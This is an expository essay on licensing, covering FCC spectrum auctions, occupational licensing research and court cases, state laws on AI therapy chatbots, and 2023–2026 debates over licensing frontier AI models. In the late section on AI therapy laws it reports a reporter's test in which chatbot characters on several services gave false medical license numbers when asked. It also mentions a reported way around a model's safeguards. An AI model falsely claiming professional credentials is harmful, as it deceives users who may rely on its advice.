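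The most direct remedy is a limit on how much spectrum one company may hold. In 1994 the FCC capped holdings at 45 megahertz in any market, out of roughly 180 available for mobile telephone service. A cellular company that already had 25 megahertz could not buy one of the new 30-megahertz PCS licenses in its own territory. After about five years of auctions, the FCC reported that more than three-quarters of Americans lived in markets with at least five competing mobile telephone companies, up from two at first. The cap was only partly responsible, because the government had also released much more spectrum. The FCC abolished the cap in 2003 and then judged purchases and mergers case by case.

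### Licenses for small businesses

The 1993 law also required the FCC to give small businesses an opportunity to take part. The FCC reserved one 30-megahertz block of PCS licenses, the C block, for companies with annual revenue under $125 million and assets under $500 million. Small bidders received a 25 percent discount and could pay in installments at a subsidized interest rate.

The C block raised about $9.3 billion, while two blocks, each the same size, together raised $7 billion in the open auction. Small companies had therefore bid more than twice as much per megahertz as large ones. Cheap credit explains much of the difference, because a bidder that had paid only a small part of its price could keep the license if values rose and default if they fell.

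Many did default. *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services* (Musick 2005), a Congressional Budget Office study, finds that winners returned licenses covering a third of the C block's potential service, measured as bandwidth times population. NextWave, the largest of the bankrupt winners, fought the FCC in court for years to keep its licenses and won in the Supreme Court. The FCC did not re-auction some of NextWave's frequencies until 2005. The study cites estimates that the idle licenses cost consumers nearly $40 billion, though these have the same weaknesses as other attempts to value a service that did not exist.

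The FCC then ended installment payments and offered smaller licenses. No small winner in the 1999 reauction failed to meet its obligations, so the credit terms and the size of the licenses had probably done more damage than the idea of helping small firms. But many winners later sold to large carriers, and by late 2004 more than 40 percent of the potential service from the 1999 set-aside licenses had passed to larger companies.

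A company could qualify as small while raising up to 85 percent of its equity from larger firms, and critics said that some qualifying companies were fronts for those firms. Fronts drove up the price that truly small bidders paid. The FCC told Congress in 1997 that 484 of 608 winners belonged to the groups the law favored, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. That count includes any front that qualified and doesn't show who was still in business a few years later.

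The largest dispute over front companies came in 2015, when Northstar and SNR claimed $3.3 billion in discounts. The satellite television company Dish had supplied most of their money. The FCC found that Dish controlled both companies and refused the discounts, and the two companies gave up some of the licenses they had won.

In an auction that ended in 2017, the FCC instead reserved some frequencies for companies of any size that held little of the most useful spectrum. T-Mobile, then the third- or fourth-largest carrier, became the biggest buyer. This helped a real competitor to the two leaders, though one that was already in the market.

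### Frequencies without licenses

In 1985 the FCC let anyone use certain radio devices without a license in three bands already used by equipment such as microwave ovens. The devices had to spread their signals over a range of frequencies and transmit at no more than one watt. Manufacturers had to show that a model met the technical rules. Users had to accept any interference they received and could not cause harmful interference to licensed services.

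These bands had seemed nearly worthless, so few incumbents had much reason to defend them. Engineers agreed on a common standard for wireless computer networks in 1997, and products that followed it took the name Wi-Fi in 1999. No manufacturer had to persuade the FCC that the public needed wireless networks, or outbid a telephone company for the right to sell them. The rule worked much like the Part 68 standard for telephones, since it limited the harm a device could do to others and let buyers decide whether the device was useful.

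Economists disagree about whether this contradicts Coase. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that his reasoning supports unlicensed as well as licensed spectrum. Hazlett, Porter and Smith argue that the government still controls an unlicensed band, because the FCC sets its size and the rules for devices that use it. A company with a better use for the band cannot buy it from millions of Wi-Fi owners. That is a drawback, but negotiating with each of those owners over a router's signal would also have been hopeless. Unlicensed use suits weak signals that fade within a building, while a carrier that must cover a city reliably has good reason to want exclusive frequencies.

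The FCC's averages for the time from application to license cover different services in different years, so they are only a rough comparison.

| Method | What a newcomer must do | Who can enter | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Prove its plan is better than its rivals' | Applicants who can afford a long case | 720 days |
| Lottery | File an acceptable application | Anyone who wins, or buys from a winner | 412 days |
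| Auction | Outbid everyone else | Companies with enough money | 233 days |
| Unlicensed use | Meet the technical limits | Any maker or user of an approved device | No license needed |

### Three national networks

More recent policy mixes these methods. In a band near 3.5 gigahertz, the Navy's radars have priority, license holders come next, and anyone with approved equipment can use what is left. An automated system assigns the frequencies. In 2020 the FCC sold 20,625 county-sized licenses in the band for about $4.6 billion. Verizon spent the most, $1.9 billion, but Dish won nearly ten times as many licenses for half the money, and three cable companies also bought large numbers. That same year, the FCC opened 1,200 megahertz near 6 gigahertz to unlicensed devices, far more than Wi-Fi had before.

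Small licenses and shared bands have not produced a lasting fourth national carrier. When T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, regulators counted on Dish to replace the lost competitor. In 2025 the FCC questioned whether Dish's parent, EchoStar, was using its licenses enough. That August EchoStar agreed to sell a large share of them to AT&T for about $23 billion and to rely on AT&T's network for its mobile customers. The next month it agreed to sell others to SpaceX for about $17 billion. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon carry nearly all of the country's mobile traffic on their networks, and most smaller brands, including the cable companies, rent capacity from them.

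Congress let the FCC's power to auction spectrum lapse in March 2023. In December 2024 it gave the FCC eighteen months to reoffer the licenses left over from the 2015 auction, including those that Northstar and SNR gave up more than ten years ago. In July 2025 it restored the auction power and told the FCC to sell at least 800 megahertz.

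## Measuring and reforming occupational licensing, 1962 to 2026

Engineers can test whether a Wi-Fi router will interfere with other devices, but nobody has a comparable test for a doctor's or a lawyer's judgment, so states license the person instead. In 1962 the economist Milton Friedman argued that states should stop licensing professionals, even doctors.

### Friedman's case for certificates

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) distinguished registration, certification and licensing. Under registration, people who practice an occupation put their names on an official list, and the government turns nobody away. Under certification, the government vouches for those who pass a test but lets others do the same work. In most states, for instance, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed the test could call themselves certified public accountants. Licensing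 makes it illegal to do the work without the government's permission.

Friedman thought certification could do nearly everything that people wanted from licensing. Customers who can't tell a good plumber from a bad one can look for a certificate, and anyone who still hires an uncertified plumber has made his own choice. Certification also limits how far insiders can exploit their position. If certified plumbers make the test needlessly hard and raise their prices, customers can switch to uncertified ones, an option that licensing removes.

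He took more seriously the argument that licensing protects people outside the bargain, since an incompetent doctor might start an epidemic. But he still thought licensing doctors did more harm than good, because it gave the American Medical Association control over the medical schools. In the 1930s the association's education council wrote to the schools saying they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its admissions. The Depression can't easily explain the cuts, since the schools were already turning away many applicants.

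Friedman also explained why legislatures kept passing licensing laws. Barbers care all year about the rules for barbers, while their customers hardly think about them, so only the barbers turn up at the legislature. He quoted the law professor Walter Gellhorn, who counted more than 80 licensed occupations by 1952 and found that license holders filled every seat on three-quarters of the licensing boards. A 1929 study of eighteen states found that none required barbers to graduate from a barber college. A generation later, states typically required at least 1,000 hours of barber college, followed by an apprenticeship.

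His argument depends on people understanding certificates and acting on them. Even Flexner's public verdicts on medical schools did not easily overcome doctors' established reputations, and someone unconscious in an ambulance can't choose. A law with selfish backers can also do good, as the early midwifery laws did.

Legislatures instead expanded licensing. According to the Pioneer Institute, a think tank, the share of American workers who need a license rose from 5 percent in the 1950s to at least 20 percent. A White House review in 2015 attributed about two-thirds of the growth to newly licensed occupations and the rest to growth in occupations that were already licensed, such as nursing.

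Requirements also tend to rise after the first law passes. On Freakonomics Radio, Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gave the example of drug and alcohol counselors. Their license was meant to be easy to get, so that more people could find treatment. The counselors came to think their work was as important as any other therapist's, and the license now requires more hours of supervised practice than a physician's.

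### Pay and jobs

Official statistics did not track licenses until recently, so the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) used a national survey of about 2,500 people designed for the purpose. They found that 29 percent of workers needed a license, a higher share than later government surveys have found. Licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than otherwise similar workers, while government certification was associated with a much smaller gain.

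Friedman would have predicted this difference, since certificate holders still compete with uncertified workers. But a survey taken at one time cannot show that the license caused the higher pay. People who complete years of required training may be more able or determined than those who don't, and might have earned more even without the license.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some states license and others do not. They compared workers in each occupation with workers in the same occupation in other states and with workers in other occupations in the same state. Licensing an entire occupation raised hourly pay by about 15 percent and hours worked by about 3 percent, and it cut employment by 29 percent.

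They then estimated the gains and losses to customers and workers. For every $10 licensing added to prices, customers valued the change in quality at about $8. Workers recovered about $6 in higher pay for every $10 they spent on training, including the value of their time. Overall, licensing reduced the combined value an occupation created for its workers and customers by about 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of the loss.

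Licensing raises workers' pay, but the typical worker in this calculation still loses because they have to pay for the training. An established worker whom the law grandfathers gets the higher pay without that cost, so incumbents can gain even when the occupation as a whole does not. The $8 figure is also evidence that licensing has some value to customers, although Kleiner and Soltas inferred it from pay and employment and did not inspect anyone's work.

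### Why comparing states can mislead

A trade is more likely to win a license where it is large and well organized, or where bad work has caused a scandal, and either condition could itself affect pay and quality. Kleiner and Soltas's comparison controls for lasting differences between states and between occupations, but it can't control for factors specific to, say, one state's locksmiths.

Licensing an occupation in one state can also change how many people work in it in the neighboring state. Suppose two neighboring states have 1,000 florists each and one starts licensing them. If 100 florists move across the border to avoid the requirement, the licensing state has 900 and its neighbor has 1,100. The licensing state then has 18 percent fewer florists than its neighbor, although nobody has left the trade. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared places on either side of state borders and found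 that licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent. These places are good to compare because they usually have similar economies, but they are also where workers can most easily move to avoid a license.

The greatest limitation is that every state licenses doctors and lawyers. As the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out, Kleiner and Soltas's study offers little evidence on these occupations because there is no unlicensed state to compare with. This is also a reason to be careful with national totals, such as Kleiner's estimate that licensing adds 10 percent to prices and costs consumers about $250 billion a year. Health care accounts for about two-thirds of licensed workers, so any total depends heavily on assumptions about work that no state allows without a license.

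### Where quality improves

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large website where customers post home improvement jobs and professionals bid for them. The site marked a license as verified only after checking it, often after the professional had been bidding for some time, so the researchers could see whether the same person won more jobs once the mark appeared. Customers responded much more to reviews and prices than to the mark. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 percent of customers mentioned licensing among their reasons for choosing someone.

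In states with stricter rules for a given kind of work, fewer professionals bid and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. The result is convincing for a job like painting, where the customer can see the work, but less so for wiring, where a dangerous mistake may stay hidden for years and the customer may still leave a glowing review. Customers may also have paid little attention to licenses because they assumed everyone on the site had one.

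Blair and Fisher, in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, used 21 million observations from another home-services site, which sold customers' requests to professionals as leads. Licensing reduced the share of leads that a professional accepted, so customers in licensed trades were more likely to ask for help and find nobody to do the job, a harm that doesn't appear in reviews or prices.

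The Institute for Justice, which litigates against licensing laws, has tried to measure quality more directly. Its *Raising Barriers Not Quality* (2022) compared Yelp ratings of locksmiths, manicurists, tree trimmers and interior designers in neighboring states with and without licenses. It also compared barbers and cosmetologists under stricter and looser rules. It found no general advantage for the stricter states. Ratings are an imperfect measure, though, because people used to better service may expect more.

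An earlier experiment avoided that problem. The Institute for Justice bought flower arrangements from licensed florists in Louisiana and unlicensed ones in Texas, then had them scored by florists from both states who did not know the study's purpose. The scores suggested that licensing made no difference to quality. The institute's *Prior Research Findings* lists the four most relevant earlier studies and counts this experiment as one of three that found no effect on quality. The institute has an obvious interest in the result, but the White House review also found quality gains from stricter licensing in only 2 of the 12 studies it examined.

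Many states required nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, to work under a doctor's supervision. Some states have dropped the requirement. Kleiner and three co-authors (2016) found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine checkup for a child by 3 to 16 percent. Where the limits were stricter, doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less, but infant mortality and malpractice premiums were no different.

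David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) studied more difficult work in 44 Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments, where nurse practitioners could treat patients without supervision. Whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor depended partly on who happened to be on duty, so the two groups of patients were similar. The nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 percent longer and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions in the following month. But individuals varied so much that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time.

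The two studies are compatible. A doctor's extra training seems to matter for emergencies and much less for checkups, which is a reason to set requirements by the task. In other trades too, quality gains are most likely where a mistake can be disastrous and the customer can't recognize one, and they are hard to find in flower arranging.

### Lawyers' fees and antitrust law

License holders could still compete on price unless they had agreed not to. Friedman had argued that private price agreements usually collapse without government help, because members undercut one another and outsiders enter. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) shows how licensing could supply that help.

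In 1971 the Goldfarbs were buying a home in Fairfax County, Virginia. They needed someone to examine the title, and only a Virginia lawyer could legally do it. The first lawyer they asked quoted 1 percent of the property's value, the minimum fee on a schedule published by the county bar association. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less.

The county association was voluntary and couldn't punish anyone. But every Virginia lawyer had to belong to the State Bar, an official agency. It had advised that a lawyer who habitually charged less than the fee schedule was presumably guilty of misconduct. It had never disciplined anyone for this, apparently because lawyers followed the schedule anyway.

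The US Supreme Court held without dissent that the fee schedule was price fixing. It rejected the argument that antitrust law did not apply to a "learned profession", because examining a property title for money is commerce. The Virginia State Bar's official status did not protect it either, since neither state law nor the state's supreme court had required the schedule.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

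Since 1943 the Supreme Court had exempted a state's own acts from federal antitrust law. *Goldfarb* left open how far this exemption protected a state's professional licensing boards. The Court answered that question in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015).

North Carolina's dental board had eight members. The state's dentists elected six practicing dentists, hygienists elected a seventh member, and the governor appointed one consumer. The law gave no public official a way to remove an elected member.

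Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 non-dentists were offering it too, often in shopping malls and for less money. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and only occasionally about possible harm. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and neither its hygienist member nor its consumer member took part. The board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle". Eight of the board's ten members during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening.

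Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the new sellers and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. The board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its license holders, and it wrote to mall operators suggesting that they evict the whitening sellers. People who weren't dentists stopped offering whitening in North Carolina.

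The dental law did not mention whitening. If the board thought whitening counted as dentistry, it could have written a rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed, or asked a court for an order against a seller. By sending letters instead, the board avoided having anyone outside the profession look at the question.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with unfair competition in 2010. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing extensive evidence that teeth whitening by people who weren't dentists was safe. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the board was not exempt from antitrust law. When people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor cannot be a competitor, and it must review the substance of the board's decisions as well as the procedure. It must also have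 the power to veto or change those decisions, and must actually judge them itself.

The board argued that the ruling would discourage professionals from serving on state boards. The Court agreed that a state may want experts in these roles, but said the state could keep them and supervise them. It left open whether board members might have to pay damages personally.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, said this board was not new. States had put doctors and dentists on medical and dental boards before federal antitrust law existed, and he cited *Dent v. West Virginia* to show how firmly the Court then supported licensing. People had also always suspected boards of serving the profession. He warned that judges would struggle to decide which agencies were too close to an industry.

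Alito was right about the history, but the boards' long history of self-interest is a poor reason to trust them. The ruling was also modest, since a legislature that wants to reserve teeth whitening for dentists can still do so by law. It must then take public responsibility for the restriction, which the letters had let it avoid.

### After the ruling

Companies and professionals soon sued boards around the country. In the best-known case, Teladoc, which arranges medical consultations by telephone and video, challenged a Texas medical board rule requiring doctors to see a patient in person before prescribing. A federal judge blocked the rule in 2015, and Texas changed its law in 2017. The association of state attorneys general, NAAG, notes that courts must decide case by case whether a state's supervision of its boards is adequate.

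States were slow to change the boards. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Review of North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* lists four attempts in 2016 and 2017 to increase oversight in the state that had lost the case. Two bills got no hearing, one passed the House and stalled in the Senate, and the Senate rejected provisions the House added to a fourth.

A decade after the ruling, licensed dentists held an average of 85 percent of the seats on state dental boards, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *State licensing boards continue to ignore Supreme Court's decade-old antitrust warning* (2025). The foundation had filed a brief on the FTC's side. The figure doesn't prove the title's claim, because the Court never told states to remove the dentists. Independent review of the boards' decisions is what matters, and the figure doesn't measure it.

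### Inside the boards

Allensworth co-wrote an article that the Court cited in the dental case. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), she examined the membership of all 1,790 state licensing boards. She then spent four years attending board meetings in Tennessee and interviewed more than 180 people in 28 professions for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She concluded that boards are too strict about who may enter a profession and too lenient with those already in it.

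The board for alarm-system contractors was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about safety or bad service. The gap may partly reflect that it's easier to prove that someone has no license than that he did a bad job. But the unlicensed contractors were competing with the board's members, and bad work was a greater risk to customers than a missing license.

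Allensworth's examples of leniency come mostly from medicine. At the first meeting she attended, the medical board gave a license back to a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. Much of the discussion was about how to have a chaperone in the room without making his patients suspicious. Another doctor lost his right to prescribe strong opioids after dealing drugs. He began selling a different drug while on probation, and the board let him return to practice. It revoked his license only after a federal court had sentenced him to prison and Allensworth had written about him, and even then it left him a way to regain the license.

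The board's overall record was not much better than its handling of these cases. From 2016 to 2020 it revoked a license, temporarily or permanently, in only a third of cases involving sexual misconduct. During an epidemic of overdose deaths, it let almost two-thirds of the doctors it found to have prescribed improperly keep practicing.

Allensworth doesn't think the members were corrupt. They usually had no connection to the accused, but as doctors they could imagine themselves in his place, and they tended to see addiction as an illness that treatment would cure. They were also volunteers with full-time jobs. License fees paid for the investigators, so members who wanted to keep fees low for their colleagues had a reason to investigate less.

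Kaynak and Rahman (2024), in *It takes more than a pill to kill*, reached a similar conclusion about discipline within a profession. They attributed limited punishment partly to shared beliefs and sympathy for the accused, and partly to slow procedures and regulators that did not have the same information. More money and better records might fix the slow procedures and uneven information, but not the shared beliefs and sympathy.

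The boards argue that only a professional can judge professional work. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why professional licensing doesn't work* describes a "grand bargain" in which the public trusts a profession and the profession regulates itself for the public's safety. The boards' argument has some force, since a layman can't tell whether a surgeon chose the wrong operation or had bad luck. It is weaker when a professional is accused of selling drugs, and it has hardly any force when a board is deciding whether a dental assistant with driving offenses on her record may work.

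Allensworth replies that boards lack expertise in weighing evidence and writing rules. She would have full-time officials make the decisions, with professionals advising them. Tennessee already regulates cemeteries and crematories in a similar way, and she found those rules more reasonable than those of the board that funeral directors control. In Britain, three-member panels, usually including one doctor and one lawyer, decide serious cases against doctors. Panel members receive training and detailed guidelines. The panels remove doctors for sexual misconduct and improper prescribing much more often than Tennessee does, though the two countries' health systems differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the panels.

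Older evidence complicates her proposal. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) found that larger and better-staffed medical boards disciplined doctors more often between 1993 and 2003, which supports her point about resources. But boards independent of the rest of state government also disciplined doctors more often, and public oversight made no clear difference. Adding a few members of the public to a board, or placing it under a state department, may therefore achieve little.

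### What the reforms achieved

States have rarely stopped licensing an occupation altogether. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in forty years, and states later reversed some of them. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013.

More states have agreed to honor each other's licenses. A license is otherwise valid only in the state that issued it, as the Cato Institute's *Case against state occupational licensing boards* points out. In 2019 Arizona began to recognize most licenses that new residents had held elsewhere, and more than twenty states have passed similar laws of varying breadth.

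Recognition seems to help when a second license was previously hard to get. Janna Johnson and Kleiner (2020) studied 22 licensed occupations and found that people in those with state-specific exams moved between states 7 percent less than others. Licensing had no such effect where the exam was national. Lawyers, who face state exams, moved more after states agreed to admit each other's lawyers.

Nurses take a national exam, and 25 states agreed to honor each other's nursing licenses. Christina DePasquale and Kevin Stange (2016) used data on more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers and found no increase in nurses' work or mobility from the agreement, even near state borders. During the Covid pandemic, states also let health workers licensed elsewhere practice. Many signed up to come to New York, but according to Allensworth the boards were too small and short of money to process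 them all.

Letting nurse practitioners do more has produced clearer gains, at least in the price of routine care. Doctors have opposed it in many states, and in Tennessee the boards still set the terms on which doctors supervise nurse practitioners. Allensworth noticed that doctors called for the highest standards when nurse practitioners wanted to work unsupervised, but cited the shortage of doctors when a board was deciding whether to let a dangerous doctor keep practicing.

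The boldest experiments have been in law. In 2020 Utah's supreme court began letting approved companies offer legal services in ways its rules had forbidden, including through nonlawyers and software. In 2021 Arizona let nonlawyers own law firms, and in 2025 it approved one owned by the accounting firm KPMG. David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford (2022) studied the first entrants in both states and found no sign of substantial harm to customers. Most of those entrants still relied on lawyers for much of the work.

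That is encouraging, but complaints are a weak measure of the quality of legal advice, because a client may never learn that a better lawyer would have won. There is also little evidence yet on prices. Utah later narrowed its program to companies that could show they would help people with poor access to lawyers, and the number of participants fell.

### May an AI system do licensed work?

Since 2025 states have had to decide whether software may do what the law reserves for license holders, and most of the new laws concern therapy. Illinois, Nevada and Utah acted first, in 2025, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for professionals, *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026). By November 2026 Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). Utah chose disclosure and privacy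 rules instead of a ban.

The Illinois law forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still cut their costs by using AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but a company cannot enter the market by selling therapy through software alone. The law exempts self-help materials and peer support, so it is arguable whether it covers an ordinary chatbot that someone confides in.

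California considered a similar rule. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) quotes Steve Padilla, who wrote the state's Senate Bill 903, as wanting to let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. The bill would also have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

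A narrower rule bars software from claiming a license it doesn't have. California passed one for health care in 2025. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after a state task force found characters posing as licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of ten popular chatbot services. On five of them, a character gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when asked. In some cases the reporter had first asked for a doctor character, but a user who did the same might still believe the number.

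By Friedman's distinction, a ban on false claims protects the meaning of a license and lets people use a chatbot if they know what it is, while a ban on the work itself assumes that they would be worse off even if they knew. That assumption may be true of someone who is suicidal, but it is harder to defend for everyone else. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, Michael Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults to a therapy chatbot or a waiting list, and depression symptoms fell by about half among the depressed people who used the chatbot. The researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial does not show that an unsupervised product would be safe. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, although it is what many patients face.

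Professional associations supported several of these rules. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the Illinois law, and the California Medical Association sponsored the California law on false claims. In early 2025, the American Psychological Association urged federal regulators to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists. Members of these associations would lose business to cheap software, but they also see patients who have been hurt by bad advice.

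Utah has gone furthest in relaxing licensing requirements. In January 2026 it began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so Utah can compare the software's early decisions with theirs. The program excludes riskier drugs such as opioids. The American Medical Association warned that leaving doctors out would endanger patients. Doctors made the same argument about nurse practitioners, and the evidence supported them in emergency rooms but not in routine checkups. Renewing a familiar prescription seems more like a routine checkup than emergency care.

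## Licensing reaches frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Utah's prescription trial and the state therapy laws govern what software may do within a licensed occupation. Under a licensing system for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, a company would need a license to release a model at all, whatever its customers use it for. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed the idea to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after his company released ChatGPT. He said a new federal agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the license of any company that broke the agency's safety standards.

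OpenAI would have been one of the first companies to need the license and one of the best placed to get it. Altman said the rules should spare smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, so at first the burden would have fallen mainly on OpenAI and its largest rivals. But a small company that did well would eventually cross the threshold and then face an agency the leaders had dealt with for years. The established companies did not all agree on this approach. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new agency and favored rules for particular risky uses of AI.

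### Permission to release and permission to build

That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They compared several ways to enforce safety standards, including voluntary certification, fines and licenses. Their main argument for licenses was that fines come after the harm. They also distinguished a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop one.

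A deployment license would work like drug approval. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to satisfy a regulator that the model met a set of safety standards, an arrangement known as approval regulation. Anderljung and colleagues thought a deployment license might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model before its release. Developers also use their models internally and test them on hired workers, so a model can do harm before it is formally deployed. Some companies may sell only what a model invents and never release the model itself. A development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. The United States already controls experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens at the research stage.

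"Frontier AI Regulation" did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, and reserved licensing for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm. It also warned that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Eight of its 24 authors had positions at AI companies, four of them at OpenAI, although the paper includes a disclaimer that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers. The warnings count against the suspicion that the paper was meant to keep newcomers out, but a legislature could easily adopt the license and leave out the subsidies.

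Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who had commented on the paper, published a critical essay the same month. He argued that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a drug, since its maker cannot guarantee what people will do with it. A regulator that required proof of safety would therefore end up confining the most powerful models to a few companies and governments, and everyone else would depend on them. He preferred to regulate harmful uses.

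Licensing was a particular problem for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to monitor models after release and update their safeguards as new dangers appeared. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but a developer that has published its model cannot recall the copies. A license that required such monitoring and updates could therefore rule out open models without mentioning them. Supporters of licensing see the inability to recall copies as a reason to require a license, because nobody could recall a dangerous open model.

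### A testing bill with an expiry date

The two senior senators at Altman's hearing, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, endorsed licensing in an outline in September 2023, but the bill they introduced two years later, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was narrower. It would have set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for the most advanced models. No developer could deploy such a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

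The bill required developers to take part in the tests and hand over information, but it set no score that a model had to reach, so complying would have been much easier than getting a drug approved. The fine was harder on small companies than on large ones, because a leading lab could pay $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and most startups could not. The expiry date was an unusual protection against entrenchment, the lasting advantage that a rule can give incumbents over newcomers. Supporters of the program would have had to persuade Congress to renew it, whereas the early medical licensing laws and section 214 stayed in force until a legislature changed them.

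### The June order and Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations. The Trump administration, which had promised to free AI companies from regulation, now had to decide what to do about such models. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump canceled a signing ceremony for an executive order in May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a version on June 2 without a ceremony. According to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some of those involved had wanted mandatory testing, but David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, secured a voluntary framework and a shorter testing period.

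The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were covered. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to those partners. The public might have to wait longer.

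Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limited only the powers created by that section, not any the government already had under other laws. The order also ended with the standard statement that it created no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not have relied on section 3(c) in court.

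The government used one of those other powers ten days later. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, for general use. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the Commerce Department told the company on June 12 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

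Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic suggested that the order came from a misunderstanding about a security flaw in Fable 5. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a critical commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, says that another private company had reported the flaw, which was a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the government had earlier helped test the model and assured the company it was safe, then gave only verbal evidence to justify the order. After private talks, the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return with safeguards that sent requests to a weaker model more often.

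### OpenAI asks first

As OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before an American model's launch. On June 26 OpenAI announced a "limited preview" for a small group whose participation it had "shared with the government". According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, and the first group had 20 members.

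OpenAI cooperated but objected publicly. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, twelve days after the preview began.

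The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. Bell's tariffs had been public, but a company planning to build a frontier model could read neither the framework nor the classified test that would decide whether the framework applied to it.

### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement amounted to licensing. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But the government was now deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it, and Congress had explicitly authorized none of this. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Londoño reached much the same conclusion from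 the other side of politics and called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice without a direct threat. Because the test for coverage is classified, a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, so taking part is commercially valuable. A developer could still stay away and bet that the government will do nothing, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after Anthropic's experience.

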